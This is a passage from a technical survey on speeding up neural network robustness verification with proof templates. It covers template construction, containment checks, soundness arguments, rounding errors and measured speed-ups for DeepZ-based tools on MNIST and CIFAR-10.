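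If we replace the zonotope with the box x₃ ∈ [0.1, 3.9], x₄ ∈ [−1.9, 1.9], the lowest o₁ is 2·0.1 + 1 = 1.2 and the highest o₂ is 1.9, so the proof fails. It fails because the box includes the corner where x₃ = 0.1 and x₄ = 1.9, which the network could reach only with an impossible pixel value, x₂ = −0.18. The zonotope is a square rotated by 45°, so its bounding box has twice its area.

Shrinking the template enough makes it valid. A box that extends w in each direction from the centre (2, 0) has a lowest o₁ of 5 − 2w and a highest o₂ of w, so it is valid if w < 5/3. Here w = 1.9β, so β must be below about 0.877. A binary search might return β = 7/8, which gives w = 1.6625, a lowest o₁ of 1.675 and a highest o₂ of 1.6625.

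The template from the earlier worked example, x₃ ∈ [0.5, 3.5] and x₄ ∈ [−2, 1], can grow instead. Its centre is (2, −0.5) and it extends 1.5 in each direction. After scaling by β, its lowest x₃ is 2 − 1.5β and its highest x₄ is −0.5 + 1.5β. It remains valid as long as

2(2 − 1.5β) + 1 > −0.5 + 1.5β, which simplifies to 5.5 > 4.5β, or β < 11/9.

At β = 11/9 the two scores tie at 4/3 in the corner (1/6, 4/3), so that corner is on the boundary of the safe region. For templates made from training images, Sprecher and colleagues widen the box by 5% at a time until a proof fails. Here, four steps would succeed, since 1.05⁴ ≈ 1.216 is below 11/9 ≈ 1.222 and 1.05⁵ is above it.

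When every neuron is scaled by the same factor, the template stops expanding as soon as one corner reaches the boundary. The toy template could still extend without limit towards higher x₃ and lower x₄, because neither change lowers o₁ or raises o₂. The expansion procedure of Sprecher and colleagues allows a separate factor for each neuron, but they widened all neurons equally in their experiments. Choosing separate factors for hundreds of neurons would need many more trial proofs.

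### Why the searches are only best-effort

Binary search finds the largest ε that verifies only if every smaller ε also verifies. This is true for a box verifier but may not be for DeepZ, which is not monotonic because the slope of its ReLU rule depends on the neuron's interval.

A single neuron is enough to show the effect. Let z range over [1 − r, 1 + r], where r grows with the noise, and suppose a later layer computes y = ReLU(z) − 0.6z. Another neuron that is always positive can carry z past the ReLU unchanged. The property to prove is y > −0.1, which holds in the cases below because y is never negative in them.

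| r | Range of z | Slope s | DeepZ's lower bound on y | Proof of y > −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] | 1 | 0 | succeeds |
| 2 | [−1, 3] | 0.75 | −0.15 | fails |
| 5 | [−4, 6] | 0.6 | 0 | succeeds |

At r = 5 the slope is exactly 0.6, so the uncertainty that z carries from earlier layers cancels and DeepZ computes the lowest value correctly. At r = 2 the slope is steeper and the uncertainty only partly cancels, so the smaller region gives a worse bound.

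The result of a binary search then depends on its starting range. A search over [0, 4] tries r = 2 first, fails, and ends near 1.38, while a search over [0, 8] tries r = 4 first, succeeds, and ends near 5.85. The search for β has the same weakness. Neither search can make a template unsound, because the verifier proves the final template, but that template may be much smaller than it could have been.

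### Which noise for which family

**Patches.** Sprecher and colleagues tried three sets of masks on MNIST:

- the whole image, which gives one template
- a 6 × 6 square in the centre and all the remaining pixels, which gives two
- the four quarters of the image, which give four

A smaller mask usually allows a larger ε, because fewer pixels vary at once. If the first-layer weights are of similar size, noise on one quarter of the image can be about four times as strong as noise on the whole image and have the same effect on a neuron in that layer. Each of the four templates then covers a wide range of values for the neurons that depend most on its own quarter.

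The masks don't have to contain every patch, because a patch that crosses a line between masks can still match at a later layer. Of the 729 patches, 676 lie entirely inside one quarter and 53 cross a border between quarters. With the centre and border masks, 25 patches lie in the centre, 680 lie in the border region and 24 cross the line between them. In these tests, the extra masks raised the share of matches by less than one percentage point compared with whole-image noise, which didn't justify the time they took.

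**Sparse pixel changes.** The same noise regions can be used to build templates for sparse pixel changes, although the changed pixels may be scattered across the image. Three pixels drawn at random from an MNIST image all fall in the same quarter only about 6% of the time, and in the same one of sixteen 7 × 7 tiles about 0.4% of the time. Ugare and colleagues nevertheless matched about 99% of random triples using templates built from such tiles at layer 2 of a fully connected MNIST network. In a network like this, a template can therefore be useful for changes to pixels outside its mask.

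**Rotations.** When a verifier splits a range of rotations into short intervals, only the regions for intervals that contain the angle 0 include the original image. The other regions may lie far from it. Patch regions all include the original image, since the attacker may leave the pixels unchanged.

Sprecher and colleagues therefore place the noise around rotated copies of the image. They divide the full range of angles into m equal chunks, rotate the image to the middle angle γᵢ of each chunk, and search for the largest noise around that copy:

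Sᵢ = { z : |zₚ − (R(x, γᵢ))ₚ| ≤ εᵢ for every pixel p },

where R(x, γ) is the image x rotated by γ. The chunks are separate from the short intervals that form the queries. In one experiment the range was −40 to 40 degrees, and they split it into 200 queries of 0.4 degrees each. With three templates, each chunk covers about 26.7 degrees and its middle angle is −26.7, 0 or 26.7 degrees. No query is then more than about 13.3 degrees from the nearest centre, compared with 40 degrees for a single template.

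A stroke 10 pixels from the middle of the image moves nearly 7 pixels when the image turns by 40 degrees, but only 2.3 pixels when it turns by 13.3 degrees. Three templates matched about 1.5 times as many queries as one template.

**Brightness and contrast.** Sprecher and colleagues used a single template, built from noise around the original image, for small rotations combined with contrast and uniform brightness changes. If the contrast change multiplies each pixel by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and the brightness change adds up to 0.01, together they change a pixel by at most 0.11. But a 2-degree rotation moves a stroke that is 10 pixels from the center by about 0.35 of a pixel, so a pixel on a sharp edge can change by roughly a third of the range from black to white. Whole-image noise with ε = 0.11 would therefore contain the contrast and brightness changes at the input, while the effect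 of the rotation would have to fall within the template at a later layer.

The attack in which each bright pixel may brighten separately is easier to handle. It changes no pixel by more than δ, so its region lies inside the region for whole-image noise with ε = δ. If the search for ε reaches δ, that one proof covers every brightness query for the image, so the verifier needs templates only when the largest ε it can prove is smaller than δ.

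Noise regions around the original image depend on the image, the network and the property, but not on the attack. A verifier can therefore build one set of templates for an image and reuse it for patches, sparse pixel changes and brightness shifts.

### FANC's tiles

FANC, the tool of Ugare and colleagues, divides the image into square tiles of κ × κ pixels and makes one template per tile. For an image of h × w pixels this gives (h/κ)(w/κ) templates. If κ equals the width of the image, there is a single tile and the method is the same as whole-image noise. (The published pseudocode starts tile i at pixel κi, which would put the last tile almost entirely outside the image. The intended start is presumably κ(i − 1) + 1.)

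Ugare and colleagues chose κ for each network by trying fractions of the image width on a few images with random pixel triples. They then kept that value for every attack.

| Network | κ | Templates per image | Time to make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 7 | 16 | 11.2 s |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 14 | 4 | 6.9 s |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 16 | 4 | 26.5 s |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 1 | 31.6 s |

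The single template in the last row took longer to make than the sixteen in the first. Each search takes 5 to 10 trial proofs. A trial with noise is slower than a patch query because its zonotope starts with one generator for every input value that may change. A 2 × 2 patch on a CIFAR-10 image changes 12 values, while whole-image noise changes 3,072. The template for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network took as long as about 200 patch queries on the same network. On the fully connected MNIST network, where a tile has only 49 pixels, each template took as long as about 16 patch queries.

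For ε, FANC tries only powers of one half. If the largest provable noise is 0.24, for example, 1/2 and 1/4 fail and 1/8 succeeds. The result can be as little as half of the largest provable value, but trying a fixed list works better with a verifier that is not monotonic. Ugare and colleagues found that an ε slightly below the largest provable value often gives templates that work on more of the compressed copies of the network. This is plausible, since a template that only just verifies on the original network has no margin when the weights change.

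A smaller ε also leaves room for boxing. In the toy network with the image (0.2, 0.2), FANC's list gives ε = 1/8 and a box that extends 1.25 either way from the centre, which is valid without shrinking. The two-stage method of Sprecher and colleagues could extend the box to almost 1.67 either way, but would need a second search.

The published tile algorithm stores each bounding box as it is, without a second search, and FANC later discards the boxes that fail to verify on the network at hand. This may discard many boxes. Ugare and colleagues compressed a fully connected MNIST network so lightly that its neuron values hardly changed, yet a quarter of the templates were invalid on it. Boxing could explain this, but FANC had also widened the templates to suit the compressed network, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

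### How to recognise a bad template

The search for a noise level may fail even at the smallest ε it tries, or return an ε so small that hardly any query could match. For the original image, a small enough ε must verify, apart from rounding errors, because at ε = 0 the region is a single image that the network assigns to y, and every interval is a single value. A smaller mask may help, because it lets fewer pixels vary. If the search has this problem on most images, the network is probably unsuited to templates.

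Rotated copies are different because the network may misclassify the copy itself, in which case even ε = 0 fails. A misclassified copy is a counterexample because it belongs to the family of rotations, so the verifier can stop without running the queries.

**The box shrinks to almost nothing.** The box has the same centre as a zonotope that the verifier has already proved safe, so a small enough box is valid and the search for β never fails outright. A low β is the only sign that the box has become too small.

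A low β can make a template useless even while its box is still fairly large. The box shrinks towards its own centre, which may differ from the values the network computes for the original image. In the earlier toy example, the image (0.05, 0.35) gives x₃ = 2 and x₄ = −1.5, but the template's centre is (2, −0.5). If β is below 2/3, the template no longer contains the image's own values. Every patch region and every sparse-change region contains the original image, so no query of either kind could then match the template. Running the image through the first k layers once is enough to check for this.

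When that happens, it is better to reduce ε and take the bounding box of the new zonotope, because a sound verifier's shape contains the image's own values however small ε becomes. Sprecher and colleagues also describe a one-layer version of the search that does this, testing the bounding box directly for each ε. Each trial needs a new pass from the input, but the template always contains the image's values.

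**The mask misses the changed pixels.** In a fully connected network, this usually just leaves some of the template's intervals too narrow for a query. In a convolutional layer, it can make a match impossible, because each neuron depends on a limited window of the image. After the four convolutions in the MNIST network of Sprecher and colleagues, that window is at most 16 × 16 pixels. Noise in the top left quarter doesn't reach the neurons for the bottom right corner, so the template gives each of them a single value. A patch in that corner can change those values, and its shape then cannot fit inside the template. More noise in the same quarter would not help, and neither would scaling the box, since an interval of width zero stays at zero.

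When this failure occurs, the template intervals have zero width at neurons where the queries' intervals have positive width. One remedy is to use a mask that covers the whole image, and another is to place the templates after a fully connected layer. Sprecher and colleagues did the latter on this network, partly because its convolutional layers were too wide for making templates. Ugare and colleagues placed templates at the third layer of their convolutional CIFAR-10 network, which is still a convolutional layer. There, templates built from whole-image noise matched 49% of queries on average, against 44% for 16 × 16 tiles and 45% for 8 × 8 tiles. The limited windows are a likely reason why smaller tiles did no better, although Ugare and colleagues did not test this.

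## Checking whether a new query fits a template, and what is still guaranteed

Once the verifier has made templates for an image, it compares each of that image's queries with them. This comparison has to be quick because it runs on every query, including those that match no template.

### The verification loop

Fischer and colleagues set out the procedure as their Algorithm 1. It allows for two verifiers, one to prove the templates valid and one to handle the queries, although DeepZ does both in their main experiments. For each query, the procedure is:

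1. Push the input region through the first k layers. This gives the query's abstract shape S at the template layer.
2. Compare S with each template in turn. If S lies inside one of them, record the query as proved and stop.
3. If S lies inside none of them, push S through the remaining layers and check the scores as usual.

If there are templates at several layers, the verifier compares S with those at the earliest layer first. If S doesn't match, the verifier propagates it to the next template layer and compares again, computing the scores only if every comparison fails. It never recomputes a layer, so a failed match adds only the time spent on the comparison. If the template search found no templates for an image, the verifier runs all of that image's queries without them.

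A query's shape may extend outside the template and still be entirely safe, so a failed match is not evidence that the network has a weakness. Only step 3 can end in "unknown".

Algorithm 1 records a result for each query and combines the results at the end. FANC, the tool of Ugare and colleagues, instead stops at the first query it can't prove, because one failure leaves the whole family unproved. Stopping early saves time on images that fail, but this saving doesn't come from templates.

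### What a comparison costs

The cost depends on the kinds of shape involved. Fischer and colleagues assess the pairs as follows, for a layer with d neurons:

| Query's shape | Box template | General zonotope template | DeepPoly template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2d comparisons | infeasible | linear program |
| Zonotope | bounding box, then 2d comparisons | infeasible | infeasible |
| DeepPoly polyhedron | bounding box, then 2d comparisons | infeasible | linear program |

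**Box templates.** Suppose the query's shape is the zonotope a + Ae with q noise symbols. Neuron i then has the interval [aᵢ − dᵢ, aᵢ + dᵢ], where

dᵢ = |Aᵢ₁| + … + |Aᵢ_q|

is the sum of the absolute values in row i of A, because each noise symbol can independently take whichever of the values 1 and −1 pushes the neuron furthest. The verifier then checks that the lower end is no lower than the template's and that the upper end is no higher, which takes two comparisons per neuron.

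A zonotope touches every face of its bounding box, so it lies inside a box template exactly when its bounding box does. Checking the bounding box therefore misses no matches.

For a layer of 200 neurons, the row sums take about 200q additions, and each template then needs 400 comparisons. Propagating the same zonotope through another layer of 200 neurons takes 40,000q multiplications, about 200 times as many operations as the row sums.

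Checking whether one point lies inside a zonotope template is fairly easy, but a query matches only if every corner of its shape lies inside. In a layer of 200 neurons, a zonotope with 50 generators can have 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. The matching problem is coNP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is unlikely.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the difficulty to the number of neurons, d. It proves that no algorithm can run in polynomial time with the same exponent for every d unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, and researchers believe they are different.

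A verifier could still use a test that misses some matches, as long as it never reports a false one. Sadraddini and Tedrake, whose work on containment Fischer and colleagues cite, give such a test. To show that a + Ae lies inside the template c + Cf, it looks for a matrix Γ and a vector β with

A = CΓ and a − c = Cβ,

where the absolute values in each row of Γ and β together add up to at most 1. Every point a + Ae of the query then equals c + C(β + Γe), and each entry of β + Γe lies in [−1, 1], so the point is in the template. Finding Γ and β is a linear program. With 784 generators in the template and 50 in the query, it has about 40,000 unknowns, and the verifier would have to solve one for each comparison.

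A zonotope whose matrix C is square and invertible is much easier to use. The verifier subtracts the template's centre from the query's shape and multiplies the result by C⁻¹. The same transformation turns the template into the box [−1, 1]ᵈ, so the verifier can then compare boxes as before. In the toy network, the template from noise of 0.19 around the image (0.2, 0.2) was a square rotated by 45°, and enclosing it in a box made it invalid. This test could have used the rotated square directly. Fischer and colleagues mention such shapes as an option but use boxes.

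DeepPoly bounds each neuron by linear expressions in earlier neurons, so the faces of its polyhedron at layer k are not directly available. Fischer and colleagues consider the linear program for checking whether a query fits such a template too slow to run every time. Linear constraints on the neurons of layer k alone are much easier to check, so a box with a few of these constraints can still serve as a template.

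### A comparison by hand

Take the toy template from before, x₃ ∈ [0.5, 3.5] and x₄ ∈ [−2, 1], and a new query with x₁ ∈ [0.1, 0.3] and x₂ ∈ [0.25, 0.35]. The hidden neurons are

x₃ = 2.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂ and x₄ = −0.5 + 0.5e₁ − 0.25e₂.

Both row sums are 0.75, so the intervals are [1.75, 3.25] and [−1.25, 0.25]. Four comparisons show that they lie inside the template's intervals, [0.5, 3.5] and [−2, 1]. The verifier has therefore proved the query without computing either score.

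Here x₄ is unstable in both the query and the template. Das and colleagues point out that any neuron unstable in a query must also be unstable in a matching template, because an interval that extends to both sides of zero fits only inside another that does the same. A template must therefore allow for every unstable neuron of every query it covers, and each one makes the template harder to prove.

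For a query that doesn't match, suppose an attacker may set x₁ to anything in [0, 1] while x₂ stays at 0.1. Then

x₃ = 3 + 2.5e₁ and x₄ = 2 + 2.5e₁,

with intervals [0.5, 5.5] and [−0.5, 4.5]. Both upper ends exceed the template's, so the verifier has to go on to the scores.

### Why a match is a proof

Fischer and colleagues prove that the loop is sound if the query verifier is sound and the remaining layers give the right class at every point of every template. Their proof starts with an arbitrary image z in the query's input region.

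- The query verifier is sound, so S contains the values that z produces at layer k.
- If the query matches a template T, then S lies inside T, so those values also lie in T.
- The remaining layers give class y everywhere in T, so the network classifies z as y.
- If the query matches nothing, any proof comes from the query verifier, which is sound.

A poor search for templates can reduce the number of matches but can't lead to a false proof, because the proof does not depend on how the templates were found. The final proof of each template still matters, and it must be for the same network and the same class y as the query.

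### Why no proofs are lost

A faster verifier would be less useful if it proved fewer queries. Fischer and colleagues show that templates lose no proofs if pausing the query verifier at layer k doesn't change its result. Writing V for the verifier, N₁:ₖ for the first k layers and Nₖ₊₁:L for the rest, the condition is

V(V(I, N₁:ₖ), Nₖ₊₁:L) = V(I, N).

Suppose V alone can prove a query. If the query matches a template, the loop reports it as proved. Otherwise, the loop computes the left side of this equation, which equals the right side, so it finds the same proof as V.

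The condition requires an unmatched query to continue from its full shape. It would be easy to continue by mistake from the bounding box that the verifier has just computed for the comparison. For the unmatched query above, the proof fails when it starts from the box, because the lowest o₁ is 2·0.5 + 1 = 2 and the highest o₂ is 4.5.

Starting from the zonotope, DeepZ's rule for the unstable neuron x₄ has slope 4.5/5 = 0.9 and gives x₆ = 2.025 + 2.25e₁ + 0.225e₂, where e₂ is the fresh noise symbol. The difference between the scores is then

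o₁ − o₂ = 7 + 5e₁ − x₆ = 4.975 + 2.75e₁ − 0.225e₂,

which is at least 2, so the proof succeeds comfortably. The box fails because it allows x₃ to be at its lowest while x₄ is at its highest, although both rise together with x₁.

Box verifiers and DeepZ meet the condition because they compute each layer's shape from the shapes before it. A verifier that adjusts its treatment of early layers to suit the final property may not meet it. Fischer and colleagues suggest that such a verifier should rerun each unmatched query from the input, which preserves the proofs but repeats the computation for the first k layers.

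### Does FANC meet the condition?

Ugare and colleagues state a similar theorem for FANC, but without the condition. Their only argument in the proof is that FANC falls back on the baseline verifier's analysis when a query matches no template. In their Algorithm 3, J is the set of neuron values that the query's shape represents at layer k. The algorithm compares J with the templates and, if none matches, continues from J, which they say is the same as running the baseline verifier from input to output.

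For DeepZ, this is true if J is the exact set of points in the zonotope. An affine layer maps each point of the set, and the ReLU rule uses only each neuron's interval to compute its slope and the amount of fresh noise. DeepZ's result therefore depends only on the set, so restarting from the same set, written as a zonotope, does not change it.

If J were the bounding box, the theorem would be false, as the query above shows. The paper's definitions support the first reading, since the algorithm that makes FANC's templates has an explicit boxing step and this one does not. Ugare and colleagues also report that FANC proves the same number of properties as plain DeepZ. Their toy example can't distinguish the two readings, because they are equivalent for the box verifier it uses.

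The claim is less certain for DeepPoly, which is also named as a possible verifier for FANC. DeepPoly's shape relates the neurons at layer k to earlier ones, whereas J contains only the values at layer k. To restart from J, the verifier would have to enclose it in a new polyhedron, which could lose precision. An implementation can avoid this problem by keeping the original shape for the fallback and using the bounding box only for the comparison.

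### Proofs that templates can add

With DeepZ, matching a template can prove a query that DeepZ alone would miss, because DeepZ is not monotonic. In the earlier example of a single neuron z, DeepZ failed to prove ReLU(z) − 0.6z > −0.1 for z ∈ [−1, 3] but proved it for the larger interval [−4, 6]. If the verifier stores the larger interval as a template, a query with z ∈ [−1, 3] matches it and is proved. The proof is sound because the property does hold on [−1, 3]. Such cases must have been rare or absent in the tests of Ugare and colleagues, because FANC proved the same number of properties as DeepZ.

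Template matching can't give a box verifier new proofs, because a verifier that can prove a template can also prove every box inside it. On an MNIST network trained to resist several kinds of noise, Das and colleagues report that the box verifier proved 31.5% of queries and that FastCert matched 82.9%. These can't both be shares of all queries, since the verifier could prove every query that matched. The match rate is probably a share of the queries the verifier could prove, in which case only about 26% of all queries matched.

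The soundness theorem allows any sound verifier to prove the templates, including one that is slower and more precise than the query verifier. The slower verifier might prove a template that the query verifier could not, and that proof would then cover the queries inside the template.

Fischer and colleagues tried this with templates made from MNIST training images. They proved the templates with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method that considers both cases of each unstable ReLU, and used zonotopes for the queries. They observed no extra proofs.

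In their test, the network classified 94% of images correctly, and they could already certify 93% at a noise level of 0.1, so at most about one image in a hundred could have gained a proof. They also built the templates around shapes that the ordinary verifier had proved, which may lie far from the difficult cases. A network on which DeepZ fails more often would be a better test. On their seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, for example, DeepZ proved only 42.2% of the patch queries, though some of the others may be false. An exact solver would probably take too long to make new templates for every image, so the templates would have to be reused on enough queries to save more time than they took to make.

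### Rounding errors

Comparing two stored bounds is exact, but computing them involves rounding, which can cause a false match. Suppose a template's upper bound is 16,777,216 and the query's true upper bound is 16,777,217. Single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic can't represent the query's bound and rounds it down to the template's, so the verifier wrongly reports that the query fits. Neuron values are normally far smaller, but a relative error of this size, about one part in 17 million, is typical of a single rounding.

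Verifiers usually guard against this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The query's upper bound then becomes 16,777,218, and the match correctly fails. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes how interval verifiers do this at every addition, while DeepZ widens its shapes by a related technique due to Miné. If the verifier stores a template as a centre and a width, it should instead round the template's ends inwards, or prove the property for the rounded ends that it will use in comparisons.

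Whether the template tools have this protection depends on their code. Ugare and colleagues built FANC on ELINA, a library of abstract shapes that supports DeepZ, so FANC can use DeepZ's widening. Fischer and colleagues used PyTorch, whose ordinary operations round to the nearest representable number, so their implementation is protected only if they added the widening themselves.

Even careful bounds may not hold for a deployed network, because they cover the network in exact arithmetic. A deployed network rounds, and its results depend on its precision and on the order in which it adds numbers. Szász and colleagues exploited this with MNIST networks that contained hidden backdoors. One network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. DeepZ, running in 64-bit arithmetic, failed to detect the danger in this network and in one of three others whose backdoors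 depended on the order of addition.

An attacker had designed those networks to mislead verifiers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) suggests that the danger is much smaller for ordinary networks. Murray tested a different kind of verifier, which bounds how fast the scores can change, on three ordinary image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding produced false proofs only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. A search of the test images found no false proofs at the usual sizes of 0.141 to 0.3.

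Protecting against rounding error can also reduce the number of proofs a verifier completes. Murray found that GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that allows for rounding in the network's own execution, lost most of its proofs on most of the models tested in 32-bit arithmetic.

Rounding is a greater concern when an exact solver proves the templates. Solvers for mixed-integer programs make numerical approximations, and researchers have built networks to exploit them. Szász and colleagues ran several verifiers on one such network and found that MIPVerify gave a wrong result, while DeepZ did not. Fischer and colleagues used MIPVerify's method to prove their templates. A false proof of a template would do more damage than a false proof for a single query, because every query that matches the template relies on it.

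## Choosing the layer and the number of templates, and the time saved

When a query matches a template, the verifier can skip the layers after the template layer. But making the templates takes time, and so does comparing queries with them, even when a query doesn't match. Fischer et al. include this extra time in a formula for the speed-up, which shows how high the match rate must be before templates save any time.

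### The cost formula

The formula uses these quantities:

- L is the number of layers, and k is the template layer.
- r is the number of queries for the image. (For rotations and brightness shifts, r earlier meant the number of intervals per range.)
- m is the number of templates.
- ρ is the match rate at layer k.
- ν is the time the verifier takes to push one query through one layer, so a full proof takes Lν.
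- λ is the time to make one template, counted in full proofs. (Ugare and colleagues use the same letter for the match rate.)
- η is the time to compare one query with one template.

Without templates, the verifier runs r full proofs, which takes rLν. With templates, it spends

- λmLν on making the templates
- rkν on pushing every query through the first k layers
- rηm on comparing every query with every template
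- r(1 − ρ)(L − k)ν on pushing the unmatched queries through the remaining layers.

Dividing the sum of these four times by rLν gives the time with templates as a share of the time without them. Since k/L and (L − k)/L add up to 1, the share simplifies to 1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L. The speed-up is its reciprocal:

S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

Templates break even when S = 1, which happens when the share of work they save equals the two overheads. The break-even match rate is therefore

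ρ_min = (λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) · L/(L − k).

FastCert, the tool of Das and colleagues, estimates ρ from a sample of queries and compares the estimate with this threshold.

Take the 729 patches on an MNIST image, a network with L = 7 and one template at layer 2 that matches 85.6% of the queries. Suppose that making the template takes as long as 20 full proofs and that a comparison takes 2% of a full proof. Then:

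- Making the template adds 20/729 ≈ 0.027.
- The comparisons add 0.02.
- The matches save 0.856 × 5/7 ≈ 0.611.

The speed-up is 1/(1 + 0.027 + 0.02 − 0.611) = 1/0.436, or about 2.3. The break-even match rate is 0.047 × 7/5, or about 6.6%.

The threshold is this low because the time to make the template is spread over many queries. With 64 queries and the same overheads, the break-even rate would be 47%. With fewer than 29, templates would take more time than they save even if every query matched. With tens of thousands, the time to make the template hardly matters and the threshold approaches 2.8%.

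### Early layers save more and late layers match more

Fischer et al. tested templates on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained one network with seven layers of 200 neurons (7×200) and one with nine layers of 500 neurons (9×500). They trained all four to be provably resistant to patches, and this training favours templates. The MNIST networks classified 98.3% and 95.3% of test images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 networks 48.8% and 48.1%.

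The experiments used DeepZ for both the queries and the templates, and ran on a desktop processor (an Intel Core i9-9900K). The times are means of three runs and include generating the templates. Only the ratios between the times carry over to other set-ups. Plain DeepZ took 2.10 seconds per MNIST image here, whereas Ugare and colleagues measured about 32 seconds for the same number of patches on a seven-layer network.

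The next table gives the results for 2 × 2 patches on the two 7×200 networks, with one template made from whole-image noise.

| Template layer | MNIST queries matched | MNIST time per image | CIFAR-10 queries matched | CIFAR-10 time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No templates | | 2.10 s | | 3.27 s |
| 1 | 18.6% | 1.94 s | 0.1% | 2.98 s |
| 2 | 85.6% | 1.15 s | 27.1% | 2.53 s |
| 3 | 94.1% | 1.22 s | 33.7% | 2.32 s |
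| 4 | 95.2% | 1.41 s | 34.4% | 2.47 s |
| 5 | 95.5% | | 34.2% | |
| 6 | 95.7% | | 34.2% | |
| 7 | 95.7% | | 34.3% | |

A match at layer 1 would save six sevenths of a proof, but few queries match there. At layer 6, nearly every provable MNIST query matches, but each match saves only one seventh of a proof. With the overheads of the worked case, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.10 at layer 6. A match at layer 7 leaves nothing to skip, so templates make the verifier about 5% slower.

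Moving the template from layer k to the next layer saves more time only if the match rate rises by more than a factor of (L − k)/(L − k − 1). For L = 7, the required factor is 1.2 from layer 1 to layer 2, 1.25 from layer 2 to layer 3, and 1.33 from layer 3 to layer 4. On MNIST the match rate rose by factors of 4.6, 1.10 and 1.01, so layer 2 should be the best, and the measurements confirmed this. On CIFAR-10 the match rate rose by a factor of 1.24 from layer 2 to layer 3, which is too close to the break-even factor to predict which layer is better. The measured time was 8% lower at layer 3.

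### Why the measured speed-up is below the formula's

The measured speed-up at layer 2 on MNIST is 2.10/1.15, or 1.83, compared with 2.3 from the formula. Fischer et al. also calculated how fast their method could be if every query matched, which helps explain the difference.

| MNIST, 7×200 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured speed-up | 1.08 | 1.83 | 1.72 | 1.49 |
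| If every query matched | 3.75 | 2.51 | 1.92 | 1.56 |
| If, in addition, comparisons took no time | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.01 | 1.62 |
| If, in addition, making the template took no time | 4.57 | 2.90 | 2.13 | 1.69 |

Only the first row comes from complete runs. The other three have "optimal" in their original labels. The last two labels add "no ⊆" and "no gen", which readers could mistake for runs without matching or without templates. Both rows still assume that every query matches a template and only set the time for those steps to zero.

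In the last row, the only remaining work is pushing queries up to the template layer. The reciprocals of the row's entries give the share of a full proof's time that this takes, which is 0.22 for one layer, 0.34 for two, 0.47 for three and 0.59 for four. If all layers took equally long, the shares would be 0.14, 0.29, 0.43 and 0.57. The first layer takes nearly twice as long as each of the next three, probably because it has 784 inputs and they have 200. No template can save the time spent on the first layer. A match at layer 2 saves about 66% of the time for a full proof, compared with the 71% that the formula assumes. Das and colleagues list the assumption that every layer takes the same time as a limitation of the formula, and suggest a version that accounts for the differences between layers.

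The reciprocals of the other rows show that the overheads in the worked case were realistic. Making the template took about 2.8% of the baseline time, or roughly 21 full proofs, and a comparison at layer 2 took about 2.5% of a proof. With the measured costs in place of the assumed ones, the speed-up is

1/(0.345 + 0.028 + 0.025 + 0.144 × 0.655) ≈ 2.03,

where the last term is for the 14.4% of queries that don't match. In terms of time, this accounts for about half of the gap.

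The rest of the gap may come from the unmatched queries, which are likely to have wide shapes with many unstable neurons that slow down the later layers. This would close the gap if the remaining layers took a little over 1.5 times as long for these queries as for the average query. Fischer et al. don't report separate times for matched and unmatched queries, so this is only a plausible explanation.

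The calculated rows show how much the speed-up could still improve. At layers 3 and 4, the measured speed-up is already 90% and 96% of what it would be if every query matched, and faster comparisons and template-making would add little. At layer 1 the limit is 3.75, but the match rate is far too low to get near it. With the measured times, templates at layer 1 would have to match about 64% of queries to equal the speed-up of 1.83 reached at layer 2.

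None of these limits can quite be reached, because DeepZ can prove only 97.0% of the MNIST queries. If all of those matched at layer 2, the speed-up would be about 2.4 instead of 2.51.

### Templates at several layers

Adding a template at layer 3 to the one at layer 2 lets another 8.5% of MNIST queries stop after three of the seven layers, which saves about 5% of the baseline time. The second template requires an extra search for the scaling factor β, and an extra comparison for each query that did not match the template at layer 2.

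| Template layers | MNIST time per image | CIFAR-10 time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 1.15 s (layer 2) | 2.32 s (layer 3) |
| 1 and 3 | 1.27 s | 2.35 s |
| 2 and 3 | 1.09 s | 2.49 s |
| 2 and 4 | 1.10 s | 2.42 s |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1.14 s | 2.55 s |

On MNIST, using templates at layers 2 and 3 together gave a speed-up of 1.93. The advantage over layers 2 and 4 is too small to matter, since repeated measurements of the same setting ranged from 1.09 to 1.11 seconds. On CIFAR-10, using layer 3 alone was faster than every combination in the table.

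Fischer et al. chose layers 2 and 3 for their further experiments because this worked well on both datasets. This choice made the CIFAR-10 runs about 7% slower than using layer 3 alone. A fixed choice can cause larger slowdowns. When Das and colleagues applied the same setting to sparse pixel changes, the results ranged from 1.91 times faster to about 14% slower, depending on the network.

### More templates per layer

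Each additional template adds λ/r + η/(Lν) to the overheads. In the worked case this is 0.047, so a second template at layer 2 would have to raise the match rate by almost 7 percentage points to offset this. For patches on the MNIST 7×200 network, with templates at layers 2 and 3, additional templates raised the match rate by much less.

| Masks | Templates per layer | Queries matched | Time per image |
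|---|---|---|---|
| No templates | 0 | | 2.14 s |
| Whole image | 1 | 94.1% | 1.11 s |
| Centre and border | 2 | 94.6% | 1.41 s |
| Four quarters | 4 | 95.0% | 3.49 s |

Using four templates matched the most queries but took 63% longer than using none, so a high match rate doesn't guarantee a speed-up.

The slowdown is also much larger than the formula can explain. If every template took as long as the first, four would have needed about 1.4 seconds per image. The three additional templates added 2.38 seconds, so each added as much time as about 270 full proofs, compared with roughly 21 for a single whole-image template. Fischer et al. attribute the extra time to making and matching the templates but don't say how long each step took. Searches on part of an image may take longer, in which case λ depends on the mask and anyone planning to use several masks would need to time the searches first.

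More templates are a better investment when the first one leaves many provable queries unmatched, but here it left only about 3%.

### Larger networks and CIFAR-10

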